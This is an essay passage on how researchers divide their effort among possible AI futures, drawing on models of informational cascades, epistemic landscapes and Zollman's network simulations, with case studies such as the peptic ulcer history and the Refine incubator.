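### Bets, prizes and grants

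If ordinary credit doesn't reward work on unlikely scenarios, people could try other rewards, such as bets. Hanson, for example, offered to bet at ten to one on emulation. A bet gives people a reason to be honest about the odds, and it can pay someone who was right when everyone else disagreed. People can even bet on disaster if the pessimist gets the money first. Someone who thinks disaster has a 20 per cent chance could accept $100 now and promise to repay $125 if it hasn't happened by the end of the bet, which is fair at zero interest.

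A bet rewards a correct prediction, whether or not the winner has done any useful research. It also needs terms that both sides can check. "Emulation comes first" is reasonably clear, but bettors would keep arguing over whether "people have lost their influence." Bets on measurable signs, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, would be easier to settle and would pay out sooner. They could improve the probabilities that everyone uses, but the research would still need separate funding.

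A sponsor could award prizes for useful research as soon as judges recognise it, without waiting to see whether the scenario it addresses happens. The sponsor would then have to account for each scenario's probability when setting the prizes, and the right sizes aren't obvious. In the 100-person example, where the odds are three to one, prizes in the same ratio would reproduce the split of 77 to 23. The best split, 55 to 45, requires a prize for the likelier scenario only about 1.2 times as large as the other.

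Prizes suit problems with a clear target. A sponsor could offer one for a monitoring method that catches a certain share of planted sabotage. It is much harder to say in advance what would count as solving gradual automation. Prizes also pay at the end, so they mostly attract people who already have a salary.

Grants pay researchers before the work is done, and they can fund a whole group at once, so no one has to switch fields alone. But ordinary grants tend to favour fields that are already crowded. According to *Resource Allocation across Fields* (Ottaviani 2019), some of the world's largest funding agencies divide their money among fields in proportion to the applications they receive. Roughly 600 people work on misalignment and roughly 30 on gradual automation. If both groups applied at the same rate, such an agency would give gradual automation about 5 per cent of the money, however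 neglected it was.

Funders can also aim grants at topics they think have too few people. Strevens notes that the American National Science Foundation does some of this, though with far less power than an imaginary planner would have. People often cite the history of mRNA vaccines as an argument for doing more. The Institute for Progress lists limited awareness of critical findings among the causes of delay in their development. But this neglected idea turned out to be right, and people rarely write histories of ideas that deserved neglect, so the example doesn't show how often funding neglected topics would succeed.

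Targeted grants can also have no net effect. Suppose the 100 prize-seekers have settled at 77 to 23, and a funder pays ten people from the larger group to move to the less likely scenario. Each person there now has a smaller share of the prize, so ten unfunded people leave and the split returns to 77 to 23. The funder can increase the number working on that scenario only by paying more than 23 people. But if credit for that scenario would come too late or not at all, no prize-seekers are working on it, so none can leave. Ten funded researchers then increase the total by ten, which in the example raises the chance of being prepared from 0.600 to 0.726.

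## Herding among people who think about AI

Herding means choosing a topic or belief because others have chosen it, beyond what one's own evidence supports. A researcher who takes up her colleagues' topic is herding if she copies their conclusion, assuming they have evidence she hasn't seen, or if she wants their approval or the jobs and grants that come with the topic. She isn't herding if she has looked at their evidence and found it convincing. The visible result is the same in all three cases, for example more people working on misalignment and fewer on everything else.

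People who hold the same view for different reasons would respond differently if a key experiment turned out to be flawed. Someone who had learned from the experiment would reconsider immediately. Someone who had copied others would wait to see what they did, and someone who had joined for the grants would check whether funders were still supporting the work.

People who join a field for the money aren't necessarily cynical. Suppose a researcher thinks she would do twice as much good working on gradual automation as on misalignment, but has a one in ten chance of funding for the first and a one in two chance for the second. If she can't work without funding, applying to study misalignment does two and a half times as much expected good. Everyone in her position will reach the same answer, so gradual automation will stay short of researchers who believe in it.

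### How a cascade starts

Copying others can lead to bad mistakes even if everyone is sensible and wants only to be right. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed this in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), using a model in which people decide one after another. An informational cascade begins when someone's best choice is to follow the people before her, whatever her own evidence suggests.

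Their model is about adopting or rejecting some behaviour, but it also fits a choice between two AI scenarios. Suppose researchers take turns deciding whether misalignment or gradual automation is the more serious problem, and both answers are equally likely to be right at the start. Each researcher has a private piece of evidence that favours the right answer two times in three. She also sees what earlier researchers chose, but not why.

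- The first person has only her own evidence, so she follows it.
- The second person can infer the first person's evidence from her choice. If his own evidence agrees, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two pieces cancel out and he tosses a coin.
- If the first two chose differently, their choices cancel out, and the third person is in the same position as the first. If they chose the same answer, the third person joins them even if her own evidence disagrees. The first choice favours that answer by 2 to 1, and the second, which may have been a coin toss, by only 1.25 to 1. Together they favour it by 2.5 to 1, and her contrary evidence only cuts this to 1.25 to 1.
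- The fourth person knows that the third would have joined in any case, so the third choice tells him nothing. He faces the same decision as she did, and so does everyone after him.

The first two people both choose the right answer with probability 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9, and both choose the wrong one with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. If they choose differently, the process starts again with the next pair. The odds of a right cascade against a wrong one are therefore 5 to 2, so the group ends up in the wrong cascade with probability 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

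A person deciding alone would be wrong 33 per cent of the time, so the group does barely better than one of its members. If 99 people had shared their evidence and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong about three times in 10,000.

The result depends on how good the evidence is and on what undecided people do. A later review by the same economists and a colleague, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, uses a version in which undecided people follow their own evidence instead of tossing a coin. Their choices then reveal more to the people behind them. This table gives the percentage of cases that end in the wrong answer:

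| How often each person's evidence is right | One person alone | Cascade, ties broken by a coin | Cascade, ties broken by own evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45 | 43 | 40 |
| 67% | 33 | 29 | 20 |
| 80% | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 6 | 1 |

People's private evidence about which AI future is coming is probably closer to the top row than to the bottom row, and in that row we learn almost nothing more from a cascade than from one person's guess.

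A well-known expert can start a cascade alone. If the first person's evidence is even slightly better than everyone else's, the second person does best to defer to her, and the group's conclusion rests on a single piece of evidence. Everyone from the third person onwards would be better off if the first were slightly worse informed than the rest, because the second would then use his own judgement. Bikhchandani and colleagues expect something like this in science. Few physicists can check the evidence for every major theory, so a theory's success should depend partly on the reputation of its early supporters.

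A crowded research topic is worth less to the next researcher, whereas an option in the model is worth the same however many people have chosen it. This difference helps limit the harm from herding. Someone who understood that she was in a cascade would put the odds at 2.5 to 1 in favor of the popular topic. With logarithmic returns, she would want the field to split about 71 to 29, so even if the cascade were wrong, about 29% of researchers would be working on the right problem.

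Herding does the most damage when researchers treat every choice as new evidence. A researcher who saw 20 people in a row choose misalignment, and mistook their choices for 20 independent judgements, would put the odds at about a million to one in its favour. She would then see no reason for anyone to work on gradual automation.

### What stops a cascade

Cascades are fragile because so little evidence supports them. In the 1992 model, a public announcement slightly less informative than one person's private evidence can make people use their own judgement again, even after thousands have joined the cascade. When private evidence is right three times in four, 81 per cent of cascades are correct. If an average of one public piece of evidence of the same quality appears during the first thousand decisions, the figure rises to 86 per cent, and with an average of ten, to 98 per cent.

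Herding for approval or money is usually harder to break as more people join, unlike a cascade. If researchers abandon their field's favourite scenario after one modest result, they were probably in a cascade. If they ignore a strong result, they probably have other reasons to stay with the scenario, such as approval or money.

Fragility can also be a disadvantage. In another of the 1992 examples, people know that the better option may have changed, but not whether it has. The chance that it has changed is 5 per cent, yet the group reverses its behaviour more than 9 per cent of the time. Researchers who study AI constantly have to decide whether the situation has changed, so some of their sudden shifts of interest may also happen when it hasn't.

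Preventing the cascade is better still. The 1992 paper suggests that a patient who wants a second medical opinion should perhaps not tell the second doctor what the first one said. It also suggests that groups may do better if the least-informed members decide first, though somebody would probably have to arrange this. A research group could do so fairly easily by having its junior members speak first.

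It also helps if people say how confident they are. Someone who says "I work on misalignment" could be barely persuaded or certain, but a forecast of 60 or 70 per cent reveals much more about the evidence behind it. The 2021 review explains that when people can adjust their choices finely to match their beliefs, others can infer their evidence and the group eventually learns the truth. If people can choose only among a few options, herding returns.

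A precise forecast can still mislead if it includes other people's opinions. Suppose one forecaster's own evidence suggests a probability of 20 per cent and another's suggests 40. If the second announces 30 out of respect for the first, anyone who averages the two announcements gets 25, instead of the 30 they would get by averaging the original estimates. They have unknowingly given the first forecaster's evidence three times the weight of the second's.

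When Greenblatt gave his dates in the discussion of Ord's "broad timelines", he explained in a footnote that he usually states probabilities closer to what he would believe without deferring to anyone, to avoid "deference cascades". Taking others' views fully into account would widen his range a little and make his median date later. He added that he can't completely separate his own view from other people's, because he formed it by talking to many different people.

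The footnote is useful because other forecasters rely on Greenblatt. Ajeya Cotra, whose own forecasts are well known, has written that she now defers heavily on AI dates to him and to engineers with similar experience, because they understand the arguments as well as she does and have used the latest systems much more. That is sensible, and she lets others allow for it by saying so publicly. But someone who treated her forecast and his as independent would count much of the same evidence twice.

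In another online exchange about dates, a critic warned that a forecaster was presenting a view as the consensus without public evidence, and that this could start an information cascade. The forecaster denied claiming a consensus, but said that in private conversations everyone they considered reasonable gave dates within a certain range. Such agreement is weak evidence if people judge who is reasonable partly by whether others agree with them.

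### Followers and mavericks

The cascade model has only two options, and everyone knows what they are, but researchers often have to find their options first. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg 2010) compares this kind of search to foraging, and *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon 2009) models it as scientists exploring a landscape.

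The landscape is a grid of 10,201 squares. Each square is one way of studying a topic, a combination of question, method and background theory, and its height represents how important the findings there would be. Most of the landscape is flat and worthless, but it has two hills. Scientists start at random places on the flat part and don't know where the hills are.

Weisberg and Muldoon compare three kinds of scientist. "Controls" ignore everyone else, keep going while the ground rises, and turn in a random direction when it falls. "Followers" look at the eight squares around them and move to a higher one that somebody has already visited. "Mavericks" prefer unvisited squares and turn back if the ground falls.

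| | Groups of 10 that found both peaks | Average time they took, in rounds | Share of the hills that 400 scientists explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 6,075 | 24% after 500 rounds |
| Followers | 0% | – | 17% after 1,000 rounds |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 | 90% after 200 rounds |

When Weisberg and Muldoon added ten mavericks to 400 followers, the explored share of the hills rose from 17 to 28 per cent. They concluded that mavericks also get followers to explore more, by leaving trails that lead them out of dead ends. The hill figures support this only weakly, because ten mavericks working alone explore 12 per cent, and adding that to the followers' 17 already gives 29. Their better evidence is that replacing up to a tenth of 400 followers with mavericks roughly quadrupled the number of squares the community visited, although that count includes worthless squares.

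Taken literally, the results suggest that everybody should be a maverick. Weisberg and Muldoon recommend a mixture of mavericks and followers only because they also assume that mavericks cost more, since mavericks can't borrow techniques and equipment from their neighbours. The difference in cost would have to be large to justify a mixture, because ten mavericks explore more of the hills than a hundred followers do.

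Followers do so badly partly because they copy in a strange way. They see only the squares next to their own, so they never learn of discoveries elsewhere, and a follower with no one nearby ends up following her own trail. The measure of success also favours mavericks because it counts each square only once, so checking or developing someone else's result adds nothing to the score.

Two replies appeared in 2015. In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson argued that deliberately seeking new approaches need not be the best strategy, and that Weisberg and Muldoon's conclusions about dividing the work resulted from errors. They also generalised the model and found reason to doubt that learning from others, as followers do, helps much when the environment is complex.

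Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, defended the older intuition that science needs some people to find promising areas and others to explore them thoroughly. She blamed the all-maverick result on implausible modelling choices and built another landscape in which a mixture does better, with one exception. According to an early draft of her paper, the exception is when scientists can move only to approaches very close to their own, the only case Weisberg and Muldoon studied.

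People who study AI futures can move further than that. A machine-learning researcher can read a paper on gradual disempowerment and start working on it within months, so Thoma's version probably fits them better. In her terms, Hanson was a maverick whom few people followed. His book described the emulation scenario in detail, but hardly anyone went on to check or extend his work, and having more mavericks wouldn't have fixed that.

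### Do people who think about AI clump?

In a 2016 Overcoming Bias post, Hanson wrote that thinkers like to join a big tribe and defend it against outsiders, especially weaker ones. As a sign of this, he noted that people kept defining the topics of articles, conferences and special journal issues so as to exclude brain emulation.

This testimony comes from someone with a stake in the matter. Tribalism could explain the exclusion he describes, but so could editors sincerely believing that emulation was a distraction. His estimate that ordinary AI got a hundred times the attention shows at most that people concentrated on one topic, not why they did.

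Surveys and headcounts together suggest that jobs, funding and training influence what people work on more than copied conclusions do. In the 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers, opinions about the most likely route to catastrophe varied enormously, whereas a cascade of beliefs should have made them more alike. Yet on rough figures, twenty times as many people work on misalignment as on gradual automation. However, the survey and the headcounts are several years apart and cover different people.

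After several groups successfully lobbied against a proposed ban on American state AI laws, Greenblatt urged people worried about catastrophic risks to consider working for those groups. He suspected that few did because the work got little emphasis and seemed low in status, and he described his post as an attempt to raise its status. He has said much the same about recruiting people to work on the long-term future, though there he also blames funders. If he is right, approval influences what people in this field work on, and a respected member can redirect some of them by approving of something else.

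### An attempt to produce mavericks

In 2022 Adam Shimi, of the AI safety company Conjecture, argued that conceptual research on aligning AI was pursuing too few directions. This research tries to clarify the problem and propose solutions, rather than run experiments. No existing approach looked to him like a complete solution, and he thought hard scientific discoveries had usually come from many partial attempts. But the field was difficult to enter, and most mentoring guided newcomers into a few existing lines of work.

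Researchers can cluster around the same approaches with little or no herding, because newcomers learn from whoever can teach them, and teachers know their own approaches best.

Shimi's answer was Refine, an incubator funded by the Long-Term Future Fund that ran from August to October 2022. It paid five participants to develop their own ideas. They spent two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and how people come to know anything about alignment, then ten weeks proposing ideas, writing them up and getting feedback. Shimi, a generalist, mentored them himself so that they wouldn't simply inherit a specialist's assumptions. Four of the participants came from continental Europe and one from South-East Asia. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about it independently, and one was fairly new to it.

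The goal of Conjecture's programme was to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own. Soon after it ended, Shimi scored it zero out of five. The participants had told him they got a lot out of it, and he was pleased with much of what they did, but none had met the original goal. Conjecture planned no further rounds.

He blamed the recruitment first. Refine had advertised on the websites and chat groups of the effective altruism and rationalist communities, so its applicants were alike in many ways and were unlikely to include a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected more strongly for independence, and taught participants much earlier why alignment is difficult and what others had tried, because even mavericks need a good understanding of earlier work.

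He also came to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions, because it leaves the hardest question, what it would take to solve alignment, to the next generation. That may be reasonable with decades to spare, but he thought time was short and preferred to work on the question himself. Other training programmes, including MATS, had also grown in the meantime. A participant in the MATS pilot recalled that it had been open-ended and that later rounds were more like apprenticeships.

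Refine was a very small test, with five people, three months and no comparison group, so it is weak evidence on whether the field had too few research directions. It does suggest that money and encouragement aren't enough to produce variety if everyone comes from the same pool.

### When people agree because the evidence has arrived

People sometimes converge because they have all learned the same thing. Within about five years, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for the time left until AGI fell from roughly 50 years to roughly five. During those years, anyone could use the new AI systems and see what they could do, so the forecasters didn't have to rely on each other's word. Someone who saw only the forecasts might still suspect herding.

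The direction in which people revise their forecasts also helps to distinguish learning from fashion. After 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, who was known for expecting advanced AI very soon, moved his forecast later, while Ege Erdil, who expected it much later, moved his earlier. A fashion for early dates would have moved both forecasts earlier. Shared evidence can easily make two people's forecasts converge, but so can deference to each other.

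The crowd Hanson criticised in 2016 had focused on the kind of AI that did advance, and the case for expecting emulations first is now very weak. The crowd's success doesn't prove that its members had good reasons at the time, since a cascade in which each person's evidence is right two times in three still reaches the right answer five times in seven. But the people who have joined since had a decade of results to learn from, so it would be unfair to describe them as herding.

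Misalignment has also become easier to study. Researchers can now rerun an incident with an AI model hundreds of times and change one detail at a time, while those who study gradual automation have to wait for institutions to change. Some of the shift towards misalignment may therefore be reasonable. The shift is still too large if it brings more people to misalignment than the extra productivity justifies.

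### Whether AI tools narrow research

AI tools may be pulling other sciences towards easy data in the same way. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, using a language model to identify those that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a 4.6 per cent narrower range of topics across science and 22 per cent less engagement between scientists. They also found that AI-assisted work moved towards the areas with the most data.

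The comparison can't fully separate the effect of the tools from the choices of the scientists who adopt them, since those in data-rich areas have the most reason to use AI. Many of the papers also predate chatbots, so the study mainly covers AI used for analysis rather than for generating ideas. A narrowing of 4.6 per cent is small, though it could matter if the topics that disappear already had too few researchers.

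For AI futures, such tools would probably help most with misalignment, where experiments are quick and data are plentiful. Suppose they made every misalignment researcher three times as productive and did nothing for anyone else. A researcher who wanted more papers would move to misalignment, even if the community had no reason to move anyone. With logarithmic returns, for example, the best division of the community wouldn't change, because log(3a) = log 3 + log a, so the value of adding another person stays the same. With square-root returns, the best ratio of misalignment researchers to others would triple.

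Chatbots can also make people's ideas more alike. *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) analysed experiments in which people invented things with or without ChatGPT, and found that the ideas of those who used it were more similar. Asked to design a toy using a brick and a fan, nine people working separately gave their toys the same name. AI agents that propose research ideas on their own seem to have a similar problem, since a very high share of their proposals are duplicates.

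These people had all consulted the same source. They weren't herding, since they couldn't see each other's answers. This problem is harder to fix than a cascade, in which the group has plenty of independent evidence and only needs to share it. If 99 researchers all ask the same model which AI future matters most, and the model is right two times in three, the majority will also be right only two times in three, however openly they explain their reasons. Asking several models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Researchers can keep some independence by writing down their own view before they ask, just as a second doctor should examine the patient before hearing the first diagnosis.

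## Keeping several hypotheses alive long enough

Disagreement among researchers is useful while it keeps them testing more than one idea, but at some point they should know enough to agree. The philosopher Kevin Zollman uses the term "transient diversity" for a variety of approaches that lasts long enough to test the options and then gives way to agreement. If the disagreement is permanent, some people keep working on the worse option whatever the evidence shows.

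### The ulcer case

Zollman's example is the peptic ulcer, a sore in the lining of the stomach or upper gut. From the 1870s doctors had two main explanations, bacteria and excess acid, and each had some evidence. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients. He found no bacteria living in their stomachs and concluded that earlier sightings had been contamination. According to Zollman, this led most doctors to drop the bacterial theory. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, reportedly with great success, but he could not publish his results and the authorities eventually fined him.

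By 1978 doctors could see that acid treatment controlled ulcers without curing them. The next year Robin Warren saw the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in a human stomach. Palmer had used a stain that shows the bacterium poorly, and a silver stain would have revealed it. Warren's colleague Barry Marshall later drank a solution of it, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. Even so, the medical profession didn't generally accept a bacterial cause until 1994, according to *Quantifying Evidence for Competing Biomedical Hypotheses using Large Language Models*.

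On Zollman's reading, everyone acted reasonably. Palmer's study was large and careful, and each doctor had good grounds to believe it. But so many believed it that hardly anyone did the work that would have exposed the mistake.

The history may not support this story. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Of these, 145 mentioned acid, but only four named bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those four discussed the idea in any detail. Researchers had apparently already lost interest in bacteria. Earlier claims about particular bacteria had failed to replicate, surgeons had an operation that reduced stomach acid and seemed to work, and many doctors blamed stress. The search covered only English-language papers and probably missed some, but it is better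 evidence than the usual account had. Radomski and colleagues also doubt that a replacement example will be easy to find, because when some scientists reject a good theory too early, the field usually stays divided over it.

In *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, Šešelja and Straßer argue that the bacterial hypothesis was still worth pursuing in the 1950s, because it had promising open questions and its supporters could have answered each of the main objections, including Palmer's. Doctors do seem to have abandoned a good idea too early, but it is much less clear that they were too well informed about each other's results.

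### Zollman's model

Zollman (2010) models research as playing two slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. Each machine stands for a method, such as treating ulcers by reducing acid or by killing bacteria. Researchers learn how often a method works only by using it or by seeing others' results with it.

- Each researcher starts with a random opinion of each method, in the form of two numbers between 0 and 4, α and β. These act like remembered successes and failures, so she expects the method to work a fraction α/(α + β) of the time.
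- In every round she uses whichever method she expects to work better, 1,000 times. She never tries the other one just to learn about it.
- She sees her own results and those of her neighbours in the network. For each method, she adds the successes to α and the failures to β.
- After 10,000 rounds, Zollman checks whether everyone has settled on the better method.

A researcher working alone can easily get stuck using the worse method. Suppose she expects one method to work 25 per cent of the time and the other 75 per cent, but the true rates are 80 and 75. She uses the second method, and because it works as often as she expected, she keeps using it and never discovers that the first is better.

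In the simulations the two methods worked 50 and 49.9 per cent of the time, which makes them extremely hard to tell apart. If researchers try each one 1,000 times, the worse method comes out ahead in about 47 per cent of cases. They would need roughly two million trials of each before the gap was twice as large as its standard error. An unlucky batch of results can therefore put people off the better method, and if everyone drops it, no new results arrive to correct them. (These researchers see each other's actual results, unlike people in a cascade, who see only choices.)

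Zollman compared three kinds of network: a ring, in which each person has two neighbours; a wheel, which adds a central person connected to everyone; and a complete network, in which everyone is connected to everyone else. The ring was the most reliable and the complete network the least. Among all possible networks of up to six people, those with more connections did worse on average. In a ring, a misleading batch of results reaches only two other people, so somebody elsewhere usually keeps using the better method.

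Stubbornness can also keep several hypotheses alive. A researcher who starts with α and β both at 4, and then sees eight successes in twelve trials, raises her estimate from 50 to 60 per cent. If she starts with both at 50, the same results raise it only to about 52. Zollman made his simulated researchers more stubborn by raising the upper limit on their starting values of α and β. With a limit of 1,000 the ring was still the best network, and at around 3,000 all three networks did about equally well. With much higher limits the complete network was easily the best, because stubborn researchers kept both methods in use and full communication eventually changed their minds.

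The ring did badly with very stubborn researchers. They needed a lot of evidence and received little, so many groups still hadn't agreed after 10,000 rounds. Limited communication or stubbornness on its own helped a group find the better method, but together they made disagreement close to permanent.

### How far the result holds

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested an earlier version of the model under a wider range of conditions. In this version, everyone knows that one method works half the time, but not whether a new one works slightly more or less often. In groups of ten, when the new method worked 51 per cent of the time, the ring reached the right answer more often than the complete network, but by less than two percentage points. When the new method worked 52.5 per cent of the time or more, there was no difference. The ring's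 advantage also shrank when the groups were larger or when each researcher collected more data per round.

With the new method at 50.1 per cent, groups of 100 connected in a ring reached the right answer every time, while groups connected in a complete network did so 99.12 per cent of the time. But the ring groups took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network. If each round were a month, that would be about 165 years compared with less than two.

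Sparse communication helps only when the problem is hard, the group is small and data are scarce. Rosenstock and colleagues find it odd to respond to a shortage of data by withholding data from people. They would rather have some researchers keep testing the option that looks worse, or have everyone demand more evidence before dropping it. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, researchers sometimes try the method they consider inferior. The ring network does better than the complete network when they do this 5 per cent of the time, but worse when they do it 35 per cent of the time.

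The case for transient diversity is broader than the case for sparse networks. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino, Pérez Velilla and Werling, 2024) reviews six families of models from philosophy, biology and the study of organisations. In all of them, groups found better solutions but took longer to agree when something kept their ideas varied for longer. This could be a wider range of starting points, different search habits, errors in copying or a reluctance to switch. These mechanisms don't simply add up, and a well-connected group may do better if it already has another source of variety.

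Experiments with people are less consistent. In one game, players combined ingredients into ever better potions. None of the fully connected groups escaped the dead ends built into the game, while more than half of the partly connected groups did. But in another large experiment, fully connected groups did best even on complex problems, because people kept trying different things despite seeing what everyone else had found.

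Jingyi Wu, another philosopher, found a way to keep variety without hiding anything. In her simulations, a research approach consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, which gives about a million possible approaches. The value of each choice depends on some of the others, so small adjustments can lead to an approach that no further small adjustment improves, even though much better ones exist. She compared two groups of 100 people. Members of one copied the best approach they could see, while members of the other copied a randomly chosen approach that was better than their own. Between rounds of copying, everyone tried small adjustments.

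The group that copied the best led at first, but the other group usually ended up with a better approach because its members had explored more possibilities. This advantage was less reliable when people copied in every round, because they had no time to develop one approach before moving to the next. Wu also tried a mixed group, in which those who copied the best did better early on and still shared in the later gains. Individuals therefore have some reason to leave exploring to others.

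### Which ways of keeping variety are worth using

A mechanism that works in a model may be impractical or wrong in a real community. Wu and Cailin O'Connor, who had co-written the critique of sparse networks, reviewed the proposals with this in mind. They reject general limits on communication, which slow everyone down and may split a field into camps that never agree. They also advise against encouraging stubbornness or confirmation bias, though small amounts of both help in simulations. In one model, a group whose findings are ignored learns more than the people ignoring it, because it can use everyone's results. Wu and O'Connor consider this a bad reason to tolerate the injustice of ignoring people.

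Wu and O'Connor mainly recommend using funding to keep several approaches alive. A funder can give most of its money to the most promising approaches and smaller amounts to others, with more for the others when being right matters more than being quick. Laboratories with expensive equipment can't easily change topics, so they may need long grants to survive a period when their approach looks weak. Wu and O'Connor also think funders should compensate researchers who take on unpromising work, because it is less likely to earn them credit. When experts disagree about what is promising, a funder could choose among the plausible proposals by a lottery weighted towards the favourites.

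They also recommend bringing in researchers from a wider range of backgrounds and taking their work seriously, and requiring companies to share research findings, perhaps after a delay. Required sharing could matter a good deal for AI, because developers have much of the evidence about how their systems behave and how customers use them.

Wu and O'Connor do allow for some temporary isolation. When the Event Horizon Telescope project produced its picture of a black hole, four teams worked separately with different methods before comparing their images. Groups that study AI futures could do this with little effort, for example by writing down separate forecasts before a meeting.

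A single researcher can also keep several hypotheses alive. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates this with the two theories of burning that Kitcher used. Each simulated chemist keeps separate predictions for phlogiston and for oxygen, along with a probability that each theory is right. In one experiment, eight chemists measured how much gas a burning substance took up, which both theories predicted equally well. Another eight measured the change in its mass, which only the oxygen theory predicted correctly.

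All the chemists started undecided. When they shared only their predictions under each theory, those who measured gas came to favour phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen. People who study AI futures also see different parts of the evidence. A specialist in misalignment who reads a good paper on gradual automation learns what that future would be like, but she may not learn how likely the author thinks it is, or why. Sharing the probability without the reasons brings back the danger of herding.

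### How well AI futures fit the model

In Zollman's model, researchers learn whether an option is good by working on it. The same is true of some research on AI futures. People find out whether a brain emulation works by trying to build one, and whether anything can stop gradual automation by looking for countermeasures. If everyone stops this work, they learn nothing more about either question.

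But much of the research describes a future without testing whether it will come about. Someone who works out the economics of emulations can show that the scenario is coherent and what its early signs would be, but can rarely show that it will happen. Most of the evidence about whether it will happen comes from AI progress and how institutions respond, and it arrives whatever researchers are studying. If every scholar of em society had left the field in 2016, people would still have noticed that machine learning was far ahead of emulation. A community that drops a scenario is therefore less likely to misjudge its probability than Zollman's model suggests. The much likelier result is that the community won't know what to do about the scenario.

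In the model, a method also works equally well however many people use it, so everyone should end up using the best one. But research on AI futures has diminishing returns, so a community that agreed completely on the odds would still divide its effort among scenarios. Only extra effort spent finding out whether a scenario deserves more research should be temporary.

Another difficulty is that nobody can check a scenario against the future in advance. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) ran 2,301 simulations of scientific communities. The simulated scientists judged their theories by the data they had collected, while Louis and Dubova could compare the theories with the truth. Theories looked better to the scientists than they were, and the gap grew as the problem became more complex. When scientists strongly preferred to copy whatever looked successful, the worst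 theories improved but the best became much worse, and the average hardly changed. Even in communities that were good at recognising quality, the best quarter of theories had a median error of about 88 under this strong preference, compared with 68 when scientists copied without regard to success.

Reports on AI futures can look successful because they are detailed, vivid or widely cited, none of which is strong evidence that they are right. A field that judges reports by these signs would probably drop its sloppiest scenarios, but it might also lose some of its most useful ones. The simulations are only a loose analogy, because the simulated scientists experiment on a world that doesn't change.

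AI changes quickly, and *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (2023) gives a reason to keep some people working on options that currently look poor. It analyses networks in which the best option changes over time. If news travels fast, everyone adopts what works now, and few people are still trying alternatives when conditions change. Communities with weak links between them keep more variety. AI safety and AI ethics have been a little like such communities, and merging them completely to improve communication might lose some of that variety.

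### When to stop exploring

The models usually set no time limit on a community's research, but preparation for an AI future has a deadline, although nobody knows the date. Researchers who explore too long will have less time to use what they find.

Suppose ten people leave misalignment research to spend two years looking for a way to keep humans in control under gradual automation. There is a 20 per cent chance that a good method exists, and if it does, they have an even chance of finding it in that time. Finding it would let 50 people switch from misalignment research and do three times as much good per year as before. A failed search produces nothing useful.

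The search costs 20 researcher-years of work on misalignment. A success is worth an extra 100 researcher-years for each year that remains afterwards, and has a 10 per cent chance, so the expected gain is 10 for each of those years. The search is therefore worth starting only if at least four years are left, two to search and two to use the result. If it fails, a good method is less likely to exist, and another search needs more time to pay off:

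| Search | Chance that a good method exists | Chance that this search finds it | Years that must be left at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 10% | 4.0 |
| Second | 11% | 5.6% | 5.6 |
| Third | 6% | 2.9% | 8.8 |

A community with ten years left should make the first search and, if that fails, the second, but stop after four years without success. With five years left it should search once, and with three it shouldn't start. The figures are invented, but the pattern is fairly general. The shorter the deadline, the fewer failures the community should accept before giving up. Governments and companies would also need time to adopt a countermeasure, so it should stop even earlier.

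A failed search is weaker evidence if the group was too small to succeed. If a topic needs 30 people before anyone makes progress, the community learns very little when ten people find nothing. A funder should decide how many people the topic needs before the search begins, because afterwards it will be tempted to blame any failure on a lack of staff.

### Reasons to move people in or out

Palmer's study also shows how to weigh a negative result. A test that would miss the bacteria if they were there is almost as likely to find nothing when the theory is true as when it is false, so a negative result should hardly change anyone's mind, however many patients were tested.

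Similarly, the lack of a visible AI effect on economy-wide statistics in early 2026 is only weak evidence against gradual automation. Suppose the chance of seeing no effect by then was 90 per cent if gradual automation was under way and 100 per cent if it wasn't. Seeing no effect then favours the sceptics by only 1.1 to 1. Now suppose someone starts out thinking misalignment and gradual automation are equally likely, with equal stakes and logarithmic returns to research. She would need evidence favouring the sceptics by at least 20 to 1 before she accepted the present division of roughly 600 people on misalignment and 30 on gradual automation. With square-root returns, about 4.5 to 1 could be enough.

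Stronger evidence against gradual automation would be companies and governments often handing important decisions to AI systems and then taking them back without much trouble, because the loss of influence would then look much less permanent. Researchers would also have a reason to leave if several competent groups looked for countermeasures and failed, even if the scenario remained likely, because research can't add much to a problem that has no solution. If a small elite would keep control while everyone else lost it, researchers should probably move to studying the concentration of power, where much of their work would still be useful.

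The case for moving researchers into this area would be stronger if organisations tried to take decisions back from AI and couldn't, perhaps because competitors that relied on AI drove them out of business. Researchers could also look for governments that pay less attention to their citizens as tax revenue from wages falls. A countermeasure that worked in a small trial would be another good reason to recruit, since it would show that more research could help.

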